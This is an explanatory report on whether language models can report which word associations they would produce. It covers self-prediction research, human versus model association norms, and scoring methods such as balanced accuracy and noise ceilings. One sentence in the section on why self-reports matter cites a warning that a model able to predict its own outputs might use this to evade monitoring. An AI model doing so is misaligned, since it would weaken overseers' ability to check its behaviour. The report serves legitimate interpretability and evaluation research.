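# Can language models report the word associations they would produce?

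## What does it mean for a model to report its own word associations?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce word associations and answer questions about the associations it would produce. For example, a model asked to list five words it associates with "beach" might answer sand, waves, sun, ocean and towel. In a new session, where the model has no access to that list, a researcher can show it some words, perhaps sand, towel, crab, holiday and volcano, and ask which of them it would have listed. Unlike the first task, which requires only associations, this one requires the model to have information about its own behaviour or to guess well.

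In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave 15 models almost exactly this pair of requests. Most other research on the question uses related tasks, such as asking a model to predict the second letter of its own answer, and findings about letters may not hold for associations.

### The free association task

Psychologists have used word association since 1879. Playfoot and Burysek (2024) write in *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* that it began as a way to measure differences in intelligence, and that people later used it to try to uncover unconscious conflicts and prejudices, or to test for "insanity". Researchers now use it mainly to study how people store words and meanings.

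In a word association task, a person sees a word, the cue, and writes down the first word that comes to mind, the associate. Participants are usually told that there are no right or wrong answers. Some versions ask for several associates per cue. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) describes a German survey that asks for three. One participant's first two associates for "Kälte" (cold) were "Nässe" (wetness) and "Winter".

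Association norms are tables that pool many people's answers to show how often each associate follows each cue. A word's association strength for a cue is its share of the responses to that cue. Strengths vary widely. Playfoot and Burysek cite norms in which 89.7% of people answered "halt" with "stop", while only 12.1% gave the most common answer to "absolute", which was "total".

The usual interpretation is that the cue activates a network of linked words in memory, and the strongest link supplies the answer. Recent context can also affect the answer. People who have just been led to think of a beach as warm tend more towards "sun" than "sand". An earlier answer can also influence a later one. Playfoot and Burysek found that someone who has answered "parasol" with "umbrella" is more likely to answer "acid" with "rain" if that cue comes next. Language models have a similar problem, because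 everything already in a conversation affects what they write next.

### Sampling, temperature and sessions

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model follows "so long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute probabilities for the next word. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program generates a list of five associates the same way, so each associate depends on the cue and any associates before it.

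A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary between runs. The model first computes a score s(w) for each possible next word w. In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, the program divides every score by the temperature T before it turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T), where the sum runs over all candidate words w′.

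If the four words above were the only candidates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise "all" from 44% to 58% and lower "that" from 8% to 2%. Raising it to 2 instead would lower "all" to 35% and raise "that" to 15%. In theory, the top word's probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, has warned in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

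A model keeps nothing from a finished conversation unless someone supplies the text again. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programs that call Claude must by default send the full conversation so far with every request. (A trial feature stores a conversation on the server for a few minutes so that it need not be resent.) It is therefore easy to set up two conversations that share nothing: a generation session, in which the model produces its associations, and a report session, in which it answers questions about them.

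Because the sessions are separate, the model has no record in the report session of what it did and can only work from what it tends to do. The questions "which words did you list?" and "which words would you list?" therefore have the same best answer. People are hard to test this way because, as Ezra and colleagues point out, they do not live in discrete sessions. They suggest waiting several days until participants forget their answers, or having one identical twin predict the other's. The test also doesn't suit an AI system that remembers all its past conversations.

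### The quantity at stake: p(w | cue)

Let p(w | cue) be the probability that word w appears anywhere in the model's list when the request names that cue. We hold the model, the wording of the request, the length of the list and the temperature fixed, because p(w | cue) may change if any of them changes.

In principle, one could calculate p(w | cue), the probability that a model's list for a cue contains the word w, by adding up the probabilities of every possible list that contains w. The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the cue and the words already written. There are far too many possible lists to add up, so researchers run the request many times and count how many of the lists contain w. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) describes repeated prompting as a stand-in for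 the underlying distribution, which is hard to obtain directly because models split words into pieces and companies often do not disclose the probabilities of closed models.

The count is closely related to association strength. If every list has exactly five different words, the values of p(w | cue) over all words add up to 5, while association strengths add up to 1. A word that appears in 60% of lists therefore makes up 12% of all the associates given. It would be a serious but easy mistake to compare a model's 60% with a human strength of 12% as if they were the same measure.

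In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), the researchers asked each model for exactly five different single words, ordered by how quickly they come to mind, and repeated the request 126 times per cue. A single run shows only whether a word appears in that list, while 126 runs give an estimate of how often it appears. For a word that appears in about half of the lists, the standard error of that estimate is about 4.5 percentage points.

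How well a single run represents a model's associations depends on the model. Rodriguez and colleagues gave three open models the cue "beach" 100 times each at temperature 1, asking for three associates and analysing only the first. "Sand" came first in 49% of runs of Mistral-7B, 31% of runs of Llama-3.1-8B and all 100 runs of Qwen2.5-32B. One run would therefore have been enough to show the whole distribution of Qwen's first answers to this cue, while one run of Llama would have missed "sand" as the first answer more than two-thirds of the time.

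Suppose a model lists "towel" in 60% of its runs and reports, in the report session, that it would list "towel". This is the best answer it can give, but it is wrong 40% of the time when scored against a single list. If the model lists a word with probability p, the best yes-or-no answer is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When p is 0.5, even perfect self-knowledge gives only 50% accuracy. Averaging the best answer's probability of being correct over the test words gives the noise ceiling, the highest score any predictor could reach given that the model's own answers vary.

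It would be fairer to ask the model for the probability itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a related task. In the example, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the model were perfectly calibrated, it would say "a" 70% of the time when asked, in a separate session, for the second letter of the answer it would give.

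Human and model figures measure slightly different things, even when the numbers are similar. In the English norms that Rodriguez and colleagues used, 47% of people answered "beach" with "sand", close to Mistral's 49%. The human figure is the share of people who gave that answer when asked once, whereas Mistral's figure describes a single system whose answers vary from one occasion to another. Part of the human variation comes from stable differences between people. Fitzpatrick, Playfoot and colleagues tested and retested 636 twins, some aged 16 and the rest over 65, and found that individuals were consistent over time in how typical their answers were and in the type of association they made. A model cannot use a table of norms to determine what it would say itself, and neither can an individual person.

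### Common knowledge, self-prediction and privileged access

A model that correctly picks "sand" in the report session may be using only common knowledge about words. "Sand" is a common associate of "beach", so anyone who has seen the word association norms, or who speaks English well, would pick it too. The same knowledge would work equally well for guessing the answers of a stranger or another company's model.

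Self-prediction means saying what one would output to a prompt without seeing that output. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π for the model's policy, the probabilities it assigns to continuations of a text s, and f for some property of what the model outputs. A model is "f-introspective" if it can compute f(π, s) directly and accurately. Their example of f is the second word of the output. Here f would be whether "towel" appears in the model's list for the "beach" request, or how often it does. They also don't let the model reason in writing before it answers, because it could then write out a list and read the answer off it.

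Under this definition, a model can predict its own answers by any method, including drawing on common knowledge. If its lists closely follow human norms, it can score well by predicting what people would say, so a raw score means little without a baseline. Binder and colleagues use the score that comes from always giving the most common answer to a type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time without considering the particular sequence, and a model that cannot beat this score has failed. For associations, a sensible baseline is the score someone could get from the human norms alone. The informative cases are those where the model's associations differ from the norms. For example, a model might put "gull" in nine lists out of ten although few people think of it. If the model predicts "gull" for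 itself but not for people, its prediction draws on information specific to itself.

Even that leaves open where the information came from. A model has privileged access when it can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. The same paper describes a case in which a model only appears to have such access. After writing a sentence, a model can often state correctly whether its temperature was high or low. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model inferred the temperature just as accurately from the same request and sentence.

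The usual test of privileged access is to train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and see whether the first still predicts itself better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports both positive and negative results on privileged access, but almost none of that work concerns word associations.

Some researchers require more than privileged access before they call a report introspective. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also require the report to come from a representation *about* the model's internal states, beyond the ordinary use of those states. They note that a model uses its hidden states to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and nobody calls that introspection. In the "beach" example, the report request contains the cue, so the model could run much the same internal process that would have produced the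 list and check the offered words against the result. Binder and colleagues call this mechanism self-simulation and suspect it explains their own findings. It would count as privileged access, because an outsider cannot run that process, but it would not yet meet Singh and colleagues' standard for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between self-modelling and introspection. Privileged access is enough for the question of whether models can report their associations.

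### Why associations, and why self-reports

Word associations are short, which makes them easier for a model to predict. Binder and colleagues found that even models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. If models make these predictions by simulating their own output, a single word should be short enough to simulate.

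Word associations also have no correct answer. If a model predicts that it would say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the prediction shows knowledge of France, not necessarily of itself. For this reason, Naphade and colleagues use only open-ended tasks and check that different models give different answers. Word associations only partly meet this condition. Nothing makes "stop" the correct associate of "halt", but nearly everyone gives it, so the cue leaves hardly any room for a model to show knowledge of itself in particular. "Absolute" is a much better test because people's answers to it vary more. Researchers can use the human norms to sort cues this way in advance.

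*Looking Inward* suggests that dependable self-reports could let people ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings. The answers could indicate how far to trust the model on a given subject, or reveal a dangerous assumption before developers release the model. More speculatively, they might provide evidence about whether the model has feelings or desires that matter morally. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise presents training models to explain themselves as a way to understand them at scale. But Naphade and colleagues warn that a model able to predict its own outputs might use that ability to evade monitoring.

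A model's prediction of its own "beach" list is a useful test because it can be checked against the list the model actually produces, while answers to questions about goals or feelings can't be checked this way. The prediction has no other practical use, since running the request again is easier and more reliable, as Binder and colleagues concede about their own tasks. A model that misreports its associations gives people a reason to doubt its reports on more important matters. Accurate reports would be weaker evidence that it can be trusted on those matters. When Binder and colleagues took models that had learned to predict simple properties of their own answers and gave them other tests of self-knowledge, they saw no consistent improvement except on a task much like the training.

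## How do the associations models produce differ from human ones?

Language models give fewer different associates than people do and repeat the same ones far more often. They also miss most of the word links found in human association norms. Researchers found this by asking models for associations and recording their answers. None of them asked a model to predict which associations it would produce.

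### The Small World of Words and the LLM World of Words

Most comparisons use the English norms of the Small World of Words, an online survey in which each volunteer gives three associates for each of 14 to 18 cues. The norms cover 12,282 cues, with answers from 100 people for each. Aeschbach and colleagues report that the project now collects associations in 20 languages.

Human answers have a long tail of rare words. In the English norms, 57.3% of the distinct answers occur only once in the dataset, but they make up just 2.3% of all answers. The volunteers also aren't a cross-section of the public. In the German survey, 71% were women, and 65% of those who stated their education had a higher education degree.

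In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave the same cues to Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue and gave the example cue "sea" with the answers "water, beach, sun". They ran it 100 times per cue, with each run standing in for one human participant. The example may have influenced the answers to related cues such as "beach".

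After the researchers corrected spellings and merged plurals with singulars, 11,545 cues remained. People gave 116,640 different answers to these cues, Llama gave 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. People left more blanks than Haiku (9.1% versus 1.7%), so Haiku gave more answers in total, but it gave only 13% as many different ones.

Llama's total vocabulary is close to the human one, but these counts include nonsense. The datasets contain strings such as "printassociatedwordsinputword", and Mistral often answered "output" or "input" to unrelated cues. The human data contain junk too, such as "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". A large total vocabulary is also weak evidence of varied answers to each cue. A model could give the same three words every time it saw a cue and still use more than 30,000 different words across all the cues.

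A more serious problem with using this dataset to measure variety is that Abramski and colleagues did not report the models' temperature setting. Rodriguez and colleagues asked them for it without success, but their own trial runs suggested that it was not the usual default of 1. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the models' repetitiveness in these data comes from the temperature.

### Overlap, networks and priming

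To compare the datasets, Abramski and colleagues turned each one into a network. Every word is a node, and a link joins a cue to each of its associates. If 20 runs answer "dog" with "cat", the link between the two words has a weight of 20. The researchers then got rid of most of the nonsense by removing links that occurred only once and words missing from WordNet, a large database of English words.

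| Compared with the human network | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words found in both networks, as a share of all words in either | 59% | 48% | 57% |
| Human links missing from the model's network | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Model's links missing from the human network | 51% | 81% | 24% |

The figures for links cover only words that appear in both networks, so they understate the differences. Models can also differ from people in opposite ways. Haiku lacks most human links, but about three-quarters of the links it has are also in the human network. Llama has more links than people do, and four-fifths of its links are absent from the human network.

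*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined networks from the same three models and found somewhat lower overlap, with fewer than half of the words in common. But the models' clusters of closely linked words matched the human clusters better than chance, so the models group words in partly human ways even where the individual links differ.

Abramski and colleagues also tested whether their networks reproduce priming, in which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. For example, people identify "nurse" as a real word sooner after "doctor" than after "doctrine". The researchers simulated this by placing activation on "doctor", letting it spread along the links in proportion to their weights, and measuring how much reached "nurse". They did this for 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated starting word. In all four networks, human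 and model, more activation reached the target from the related word. Activation also correlated with people's reaction times, at between −0.61 and −0.66 in every network, so people tended to recognise a word faster when it received more activation.

The priming test is easy to pass. One item compares how fast people recognise "britain" after "england" and after "like", and any network with sensible links should predict which is faster. Haiku's network had the strongest correlation of the four despite lacking 84% of the human links, so a model can pass this test and still give quite different associates from people.

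Harder tests produced mixed results. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, collected associations from two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, in more than a million separate sessions each. They used the resulting networks to estimate how closely related two words are, counting indirect as well as direct links. GPT-4o's estimates agreed with people's similarity ratings about as well as the human network's estimates did on all three sets of ratings, while Llama's did so on only one.

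The models were worse at reproducing which words come up most often as associates. People quickly recognise words that they often give as associates, but counts of how often the models gave each word predicted recognition speed less well than human counts did. Of the 100 most frequent human associates, 54 were also in GPT-4o's top 100 and 43 in Llama's. "Water" and "money" ranked high for both people and models, but "sex" was more prominent among people and "computer" among the models.

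### Word frequency and concreteness

To measure the effect of temperature, Rodriguez and colleagues ran 490 of the English cues through Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B at four temperatures (0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2). They did 100 runs per cue at each temperature and again analysed only the first associate.

They first compared how common the answers are, dividing the answer's frequency in Wikipedia by the cue's for each distinct pair of cue and answer. On average, human answers were as common as their cues. Mistral's were about 1.6 times as common, Llama's 2.6 times and Qwen's 4.7 times. The source of the answer explained under 1% of the variation, because frequencies vary so much from pair to pair. Each distinct pair counts once, however many people gave it, so the many rare human answers pull the human average down.

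In all four sources, rare and moderately common cues, about three-quarters of the total, drew answers more common than themselves, while very common cues drew rarer ones. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the frequencies of cues and answers were only weakly correlated (0.16), and even if they were unrelated, a rare cue would usually get a more common answer. The shared pattern is therefore weak evidence that models organise words as people do.

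Concreteness was measured with human ratings from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and the ratings of cue and answer had a correlation of 0.50. Both people and models tended to answer abstract cues with more concrete words. People moved further towards the concrete when the cue was abstract, whereas models did so more when the cue was already concrete. Temperature made almost no difference to these results or to those for frequency.

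People give fewer different answers to concrete cues than to abstract ones. An earlier study by Abramski's group, which Rodriguez and colleagues mention, did not find the same effect in models.

### How much a model's answers vary between runs

For "beach", the share answering "sand" shows only part of the difference between people and models. The number of other first answers, with the models at temperature 1, varies too:

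| | Share answering "sand" | Number of other answers | Average share of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 29 | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 16 | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 3 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 0 | – |

Mistral gives about half as many alternatives to "sand" as people do. Llama gives "sand" less often than people do, but it is much more repetitive because it gives only three other words in the remaining 69% of its runs.

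Counting different answers measures variety, but a model could get a high count by answering at random. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also measured typicality, which is how closely a model's answers match the ones people commonly give. Let S(c, r) be the human association strength of the word r for the cue c. The typicality of that answer is

(S(c, r) − mean of S for c) / standard deviation of S for c,

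where the mean and standard deviation run over all the different human answers to the cue. For "beach", 30 answers share 100% of the responses, so the mean is 3.3%. "Sand", at 47%, lies far above it and gets a high positive score. A word that nobody gave has a share of zero and a negative score.

The researchers then averaged these scores over the 100 runs, counting repeated answers each time. People's own answers average 1.67 on this scale. Any group of people includes some who say something unusual, so a score above 1.67 means that a model sticks to popular answers more than a group of people does, not that it is more humanlike.

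The table below gives the average number of different first answers per cue, followed by the average typicality. The figures for people are 38.4 and 1.67.

| Temperature | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 / 1.62 | 14.5 / 1.50 | 24.6 / 0.97 | 33.8 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 / 2.07 | 6.8 / 1.81 | 16.5 / 1.41 | 27.5 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.1 / 2.60 | 1.4 / 2.56 | 1.8 / 2.52 | 2.6 / 2.47 |

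Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but less typical. A model's most probable answers are usually also the most popular human ones. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so some runs shift to less probable answers, many of which few or no people would give. At temperature 2, Mistral produced 9,749 different first answers across all the cues, more than the 9,175 that people gave, but its typicality fell to 0.63, well under half the human figure. No model at any temperature matched people on both variety and typicality.

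Raising the temperature barely increases the variety of Qwen's answers. Its top answer is so much more probable than the rest that the model gives fewer than three different answers per cue even at a temperature of 2. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person, and the two smaller models to a group of individuals with their own quirks. They suggest that size explains the difference. That may be right, but they tested only one larger model, and its developer and training were also different.

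Xiao and colleagues' results do show that larger models can be very repetitive. They measured variety with entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and rises by one bit each time the number of equally common answers doubles:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of answers to a cue that are the word x.

GPT-4o averaged 2.86 bits less than people and Llama-3.1-70B 2.91 bits less. A gap of that size corresponds to having about one-seventh as many equally common answers. (The small difference between the models may not mean much, because GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1 and Llama at 0.6.)

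The models' associations were less varied than people's even though the researchers had tried to make the models vary. They began each session by telling the model to be a particular person, with the age, gender, education, dialect and location of a real participant in the human survey. Some differences between groups of people still almost disappeared. For example, responses from people with a bachelor's degree had an entropy 0.31 bits higher than responses from people who had only finished high school. The difference was 0.05 bits when GPT-4o played these groups, and Llama showed no significant difference. Short descriptions like these may contain too little detail to change a model's associations much.

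Xiao and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL(human‖model) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P(i) is the human share of answer i and Q(i) the model's share.

GPT-4o scored 11.09 and Llama 12.46. The formula gives infinity whenever people use a word that the model never does, so researchers have to replace the model's zeros with another value to get a finite score. The size of the scores depends on that value, which makes the ranking more useful than the numbers.

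### Emotional words and gender

Models differ from humans partly in the kind of word they choose. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) compared human and model associations for 40 emotional cues in Slovene, 20 positive (such as "freedom") and 20 negative (such as "death"). They asked Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene, for three associates per cue.

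Claude's answers overlapped with the human ones by 23%, Llama's by 18% and GaMS's by 14%. The researchers note that the overlap between people typically doesn't exceed 40%, so the gap between models and people is smaller than these figures alone suggest. The figures also don't establish a ranking, because with three associations for each of 40 cues, Claude's lead over Llama is only six words out of 120. The models agreed with one another even less, by 12.5% to 17.5%, which suggests that each has its own associations.

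The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in the cue. On a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive), human answers to negative cues averaged 0.37, while the models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.29. For positive cues, people averaged 0.73 and Llama and Claude both averaged 0.78, but GaMS averaged 0.71, slightly below people.

Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the lack of antonyms in the models' answers partly explains this. People often answer a word with its opposite, which pulls their average towards the middle, but the models almost never did. The models tended to give near-synonyms and words of the same grammatical type. For "dangerous", they gave words such as "risky" and "hazardous", while people gave "man", "dog" and "human".

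People also made rhymes, jokes and personal references. The paper's title comes from someone who answered "resnica" (truth) with "ni plenica" (no diaper), which rhymes in Slovene. The comparison of variety is not quite fair, though, because the human data contain about 60 associates per cue, whereas each model seems to have supplied only three, and a larger collection will contain more oddities. Vintar and Javoršek warn that 40 cues are too few to generalise from.

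Models can also share a human bias that the prompt doesn't mention. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) reanalysed people's associations from the Small World of Words and three models' associations from the LLM World of Words. They used 12 language models' numerical representations of word meaning to score each associate from feminine to masculine, and compared these scores with the cue's concreteness. More abstract cues drew more masculine associates from people and from all three models.

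The correlation between concreteness and masculinity is small. It averaged −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama, −0.18 for Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, so a cue's concreteness explains roughly 2% to 5% of the variation in masculinity. Whether models exaggerate the human bias depends on which system does the scoring. With OpenAI's system, the correlation was −0.21 for people and −0.35 for Llama. With ConceptNet, some of the models' correlations were positive. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses association networks to compare a wider range of social biases.

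### Newer models

Newer systems have replaced all the models discussed so far in this section, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The LLM World of Words and everything built on it, such as the finding about gender, rely on small models from 2024 or earlier. The exact overlaps and counts probably don't apply to current models, and the general finding that models vary less than people needs to be retested on them.

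*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, with 173 American students on a task related to word association but looser. Students gave up to four words, images or feelings for each of five cities, such as Nashville. The models played college students and gave four adjectives or short phrases.

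This study combined the city associations with two sentence-completion tasks and counted the different words in each set of 173 responses. GPT-5.1 used about 400 more different words than GPT-3.5, other things being equal, though it also wrote longer answers. The range of words therefore did not simply narrow in newer models. The wording of the request can matter as much as the temperature. Asking a model to be creative and to think about the city's attractions, sights and events added about 370 different words compared with the basic prompt, while raising the temperature by a full point added about 350.

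Temperature is also useful only within a limited range. In France and Albinsson's trial runs, OpenAI's models gave almost the same output every time at temperatures below 1. At about 1.6 and above, some answers started normally and then turned into odd symbols and fragments of other languages. Some of the variety that Rodriguez and colleagues measured at temperature 2 may be similar nonsense, since an answer doesn't have to make sense to count as different.

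People's associations were also more varied than models' when the cue was a picture. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people's associations with ambiguous images had higher entropy than those of GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B in all five social domains tested. However, the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and neither is current.

### Are a model's associations easier to predict?

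A model's associations should be easier to predict than those of a group of people because its answers change less. When people were given "beach", 47% answered "sand" first. "Sand" and the three next most common answers would cover between 52% and 74% of people's first answers, depending on how the other answers divide the remaining 53%. Four words covered all of Llama's first answers in 100 runs, and one word covered all of Qwen's. For a model this repetitive, the noise ceiling on first answers is close to 100%.

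The advantage shrinks at high temperatures for Mistral and Llama, but hardly at all for Qwen. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only first answers, and the advantage may also be smaller for complete lists, since a list of five gives a model more chances to vary.

A repetitive model is easier for outsiders to predict too. Qwen mostly gives the answers that people give most often, so an outsider could predict many of its answers from the human norms alone.

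Some cues could still reveal self-knowledge, because the model keeps answering them with words that few people give. At temperature 1, Qwen never gave more than four different first answers to any cue, yet its average typicality was below zero for some cues.

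## How well do models recognise which words they would have listed?

In the only direct test so far, models recognised nearly all the words they had listed, but also claimed to have listed many that they hadn't. The best of 15 models judged 63% of the words correctly, where a coin flip would get 50%. How much that score shows about the models' knowledge of their own associations depends on how many of the words really were in the lists and how much the lists change between runs.

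### The association test

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria took the cues and test words for their Self-Execution Benchmark from a dataset of cards for the party game Taboo. In Taboo, a player gets teammates to guess a keyword without saying the words most likely to give it away. Woblick's *Taboo Data* (2021), a free collection of Taboo cards, lists "Grizzly", "Honey" and "Pooh" as forbidden words for the keyword "Bear".

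In the generation session, the model lists five words it associates with the keyword. In the report session, it gets the words from the card as options and reports which were in the list. The researchers then check each option word against the list.

Suppose a model answers "bear" with "forest", "honey", "grizzly", "cub" and "fur". In the report session, the card shows "grizzly", "honey" and "Pooh", and the model picks all three. It scores two out of three because it did not list "Pooh".

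The test doesn't score "forest", "cub" or "fur", because they aren't on the card. It therefore measures only whether a model recognises words that people already connect with the cue, and leaves out most of the unusual associates that would reveal more about self-knowledge.

The number of options can also vary, since Woblick asks contributors for at least three or four words per card. The researchers score each word separately, so a card with eight words would count twice as much as a card with four.

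The 15 models ranged from small open models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to some of the strongest systems of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. All ran at default settings, and all the material was in English.

### Results

The highest score was 63%, by o4-mini. The models had very high recall, or hit rate: they answered yes to nearly all the option words that were in their lists. Their precision was low because many of the words they answered yes to were not in the lists.

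The benchmark also tests whether models can predict which requests they will refuse and which questions they will find difficult. Models generally did poorly on these tests as well, and larger or more capable models did not do consistently better. On the benchmark as a whole, only o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 66.7%.

Overall self-execution scores still had a correlation of 0.59 with general ability, which Ezra and colleagues estimated from each model's results on nine common benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming. With only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. Scores on the separate self-execution tests were often nearly uncorrelated with one another, so a model's ability to predict its refusals is a poor guide to how well it will recognise its associations.

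### Is 50% the right baseline?

Ezra and colleagues compared the models' scores with 50%, the average score for a coin flip however many of the words were in the list. Binder and colleagues use a stricter baseline, the score from always giving the more common answer.

The score a model can get by always giving the same answer depends on the base rate, the share of offered words that were in the model's list. Always answering yes scores the base rate, and always answering no scores 100% minus the base rate. If the base rate is 30% or 70%, the better of the two scores 70%. A score of 63% beats both only if the base rate is between 37% and 63%.

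A model scores higher than it would by always saying no only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of its yeses are correct. Always saying no gets every absent word right and every listed word wrong. Compared with that strategy, a model gains one point for each correct yes and loses one for each false yes, so high recall cannot make up for precision below 50%.

The base rate also makes it harder to compare models. Each model writes its own lists, so a model that lists more of the words on the cards has a higher base rate, and a tendency to say yes causes it fewer errors. Part of o4-mini's lead could come from which words it listed rather than from better judgement of which words it would have listed.

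Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, correct for this in other self-prediction tasks by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which is given how often each answer is correct for that model but not the individual question. They call the remainder "skill". A skill of zero means the model's reports are no better than the dummy's. For the association test, the dummy would score the larger of b and 1 − b, calculated separately for each model.

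### A worked example of balanced accuracy

A model can score below this baseline even if it has some ability to recognise the words it would have listed. In an example with invented numbers, a model judges 1,000 option words, 300 of which were in its lists. It answers yes to 650 words, and 285 of those were in its lists.

| | In the list | Not in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 285 | 365 | 650 |
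| Model says no | 15 | 335 | 350 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model gives 285 correct yeses and 335 correct noes, for an accuracy of 62%. This is lower than the 70% it would score by always answering no.

Yet the model clearly distinguishes between the two groups of words, saying yes to 95% of the words it listed and only 52% of the words it didn't. If it had said yes to 650 words picked at random, its accuracy would have been about 44%. Its noes are more reliable than its yeses, since 335 of the 350 noes are correct, compared with only 44% of the yeses.

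Balanced accuracy captures this difference. It is the average of the hit rate on words that were in the list and the correct-rejection rate on words that were not:

balanced accuracy = (285/300 + 335/700) / 2 = (95.0% + 47.9%) / 2 ≈ 71%

A model that always answers no gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it is right about all the absent words and none of the listed ones. Always answering yes or guessing at random also gets 50%. So 50% is the right baseline for balanced accuracy whatever the base rate, but not for raw accuracy.

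The next table keeps the model's hit rate and correct-rejection rate the same and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Raw accuracy | Precision | Always giving the commoner answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 17% | 90% | 71% |
| 30% | 62% | 44% | 70% | 71% |
| 50% | 71% | 65% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 81% | 81% | 70% | 71% |

Models with the same ability to recognise their words could score anywhere from 53% to 81%. Low precision can also be partly due to a low base rate, since a model has more chances to make false claims when few of the options were in its list.

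*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing AI judges, which grade other models' answers. In one example, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) because most answers were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

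Balanced accuracy can also hide a model's tendency to claim too many words. A model with a 95% hit rate and a 48% correct-rejection rate has this tendency, but it gets about the same score as a model with 71% on both, which does not. It is best to report both rates along with their average.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score possible given that a model's lists vary between runs. For raw accuracy over n option words, where word i appears in the model's list with probability pᵢ, it is:

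noise ceiling = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Here is the calculation for five illustrative words offered with the cue "beach":

| Word | p | Best answer | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 1 | yes | 1 |
| sun | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| towel | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 |
| crab | 0.2 | no | 0.8 |
| volcano | 0 | no | 1 |

The best possible score on these words averages 86%, not 100%, so a model that scored 63% on similar words would be 23 percentage points short of it.

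Ezra and colleagues drew only one list per cue, so the actual ceiling for their test is unknown. Estimating p from a single list gives 1 or 0 for every word, which makes the ceiling appear to be 100% even if the model's answers vary a lot.

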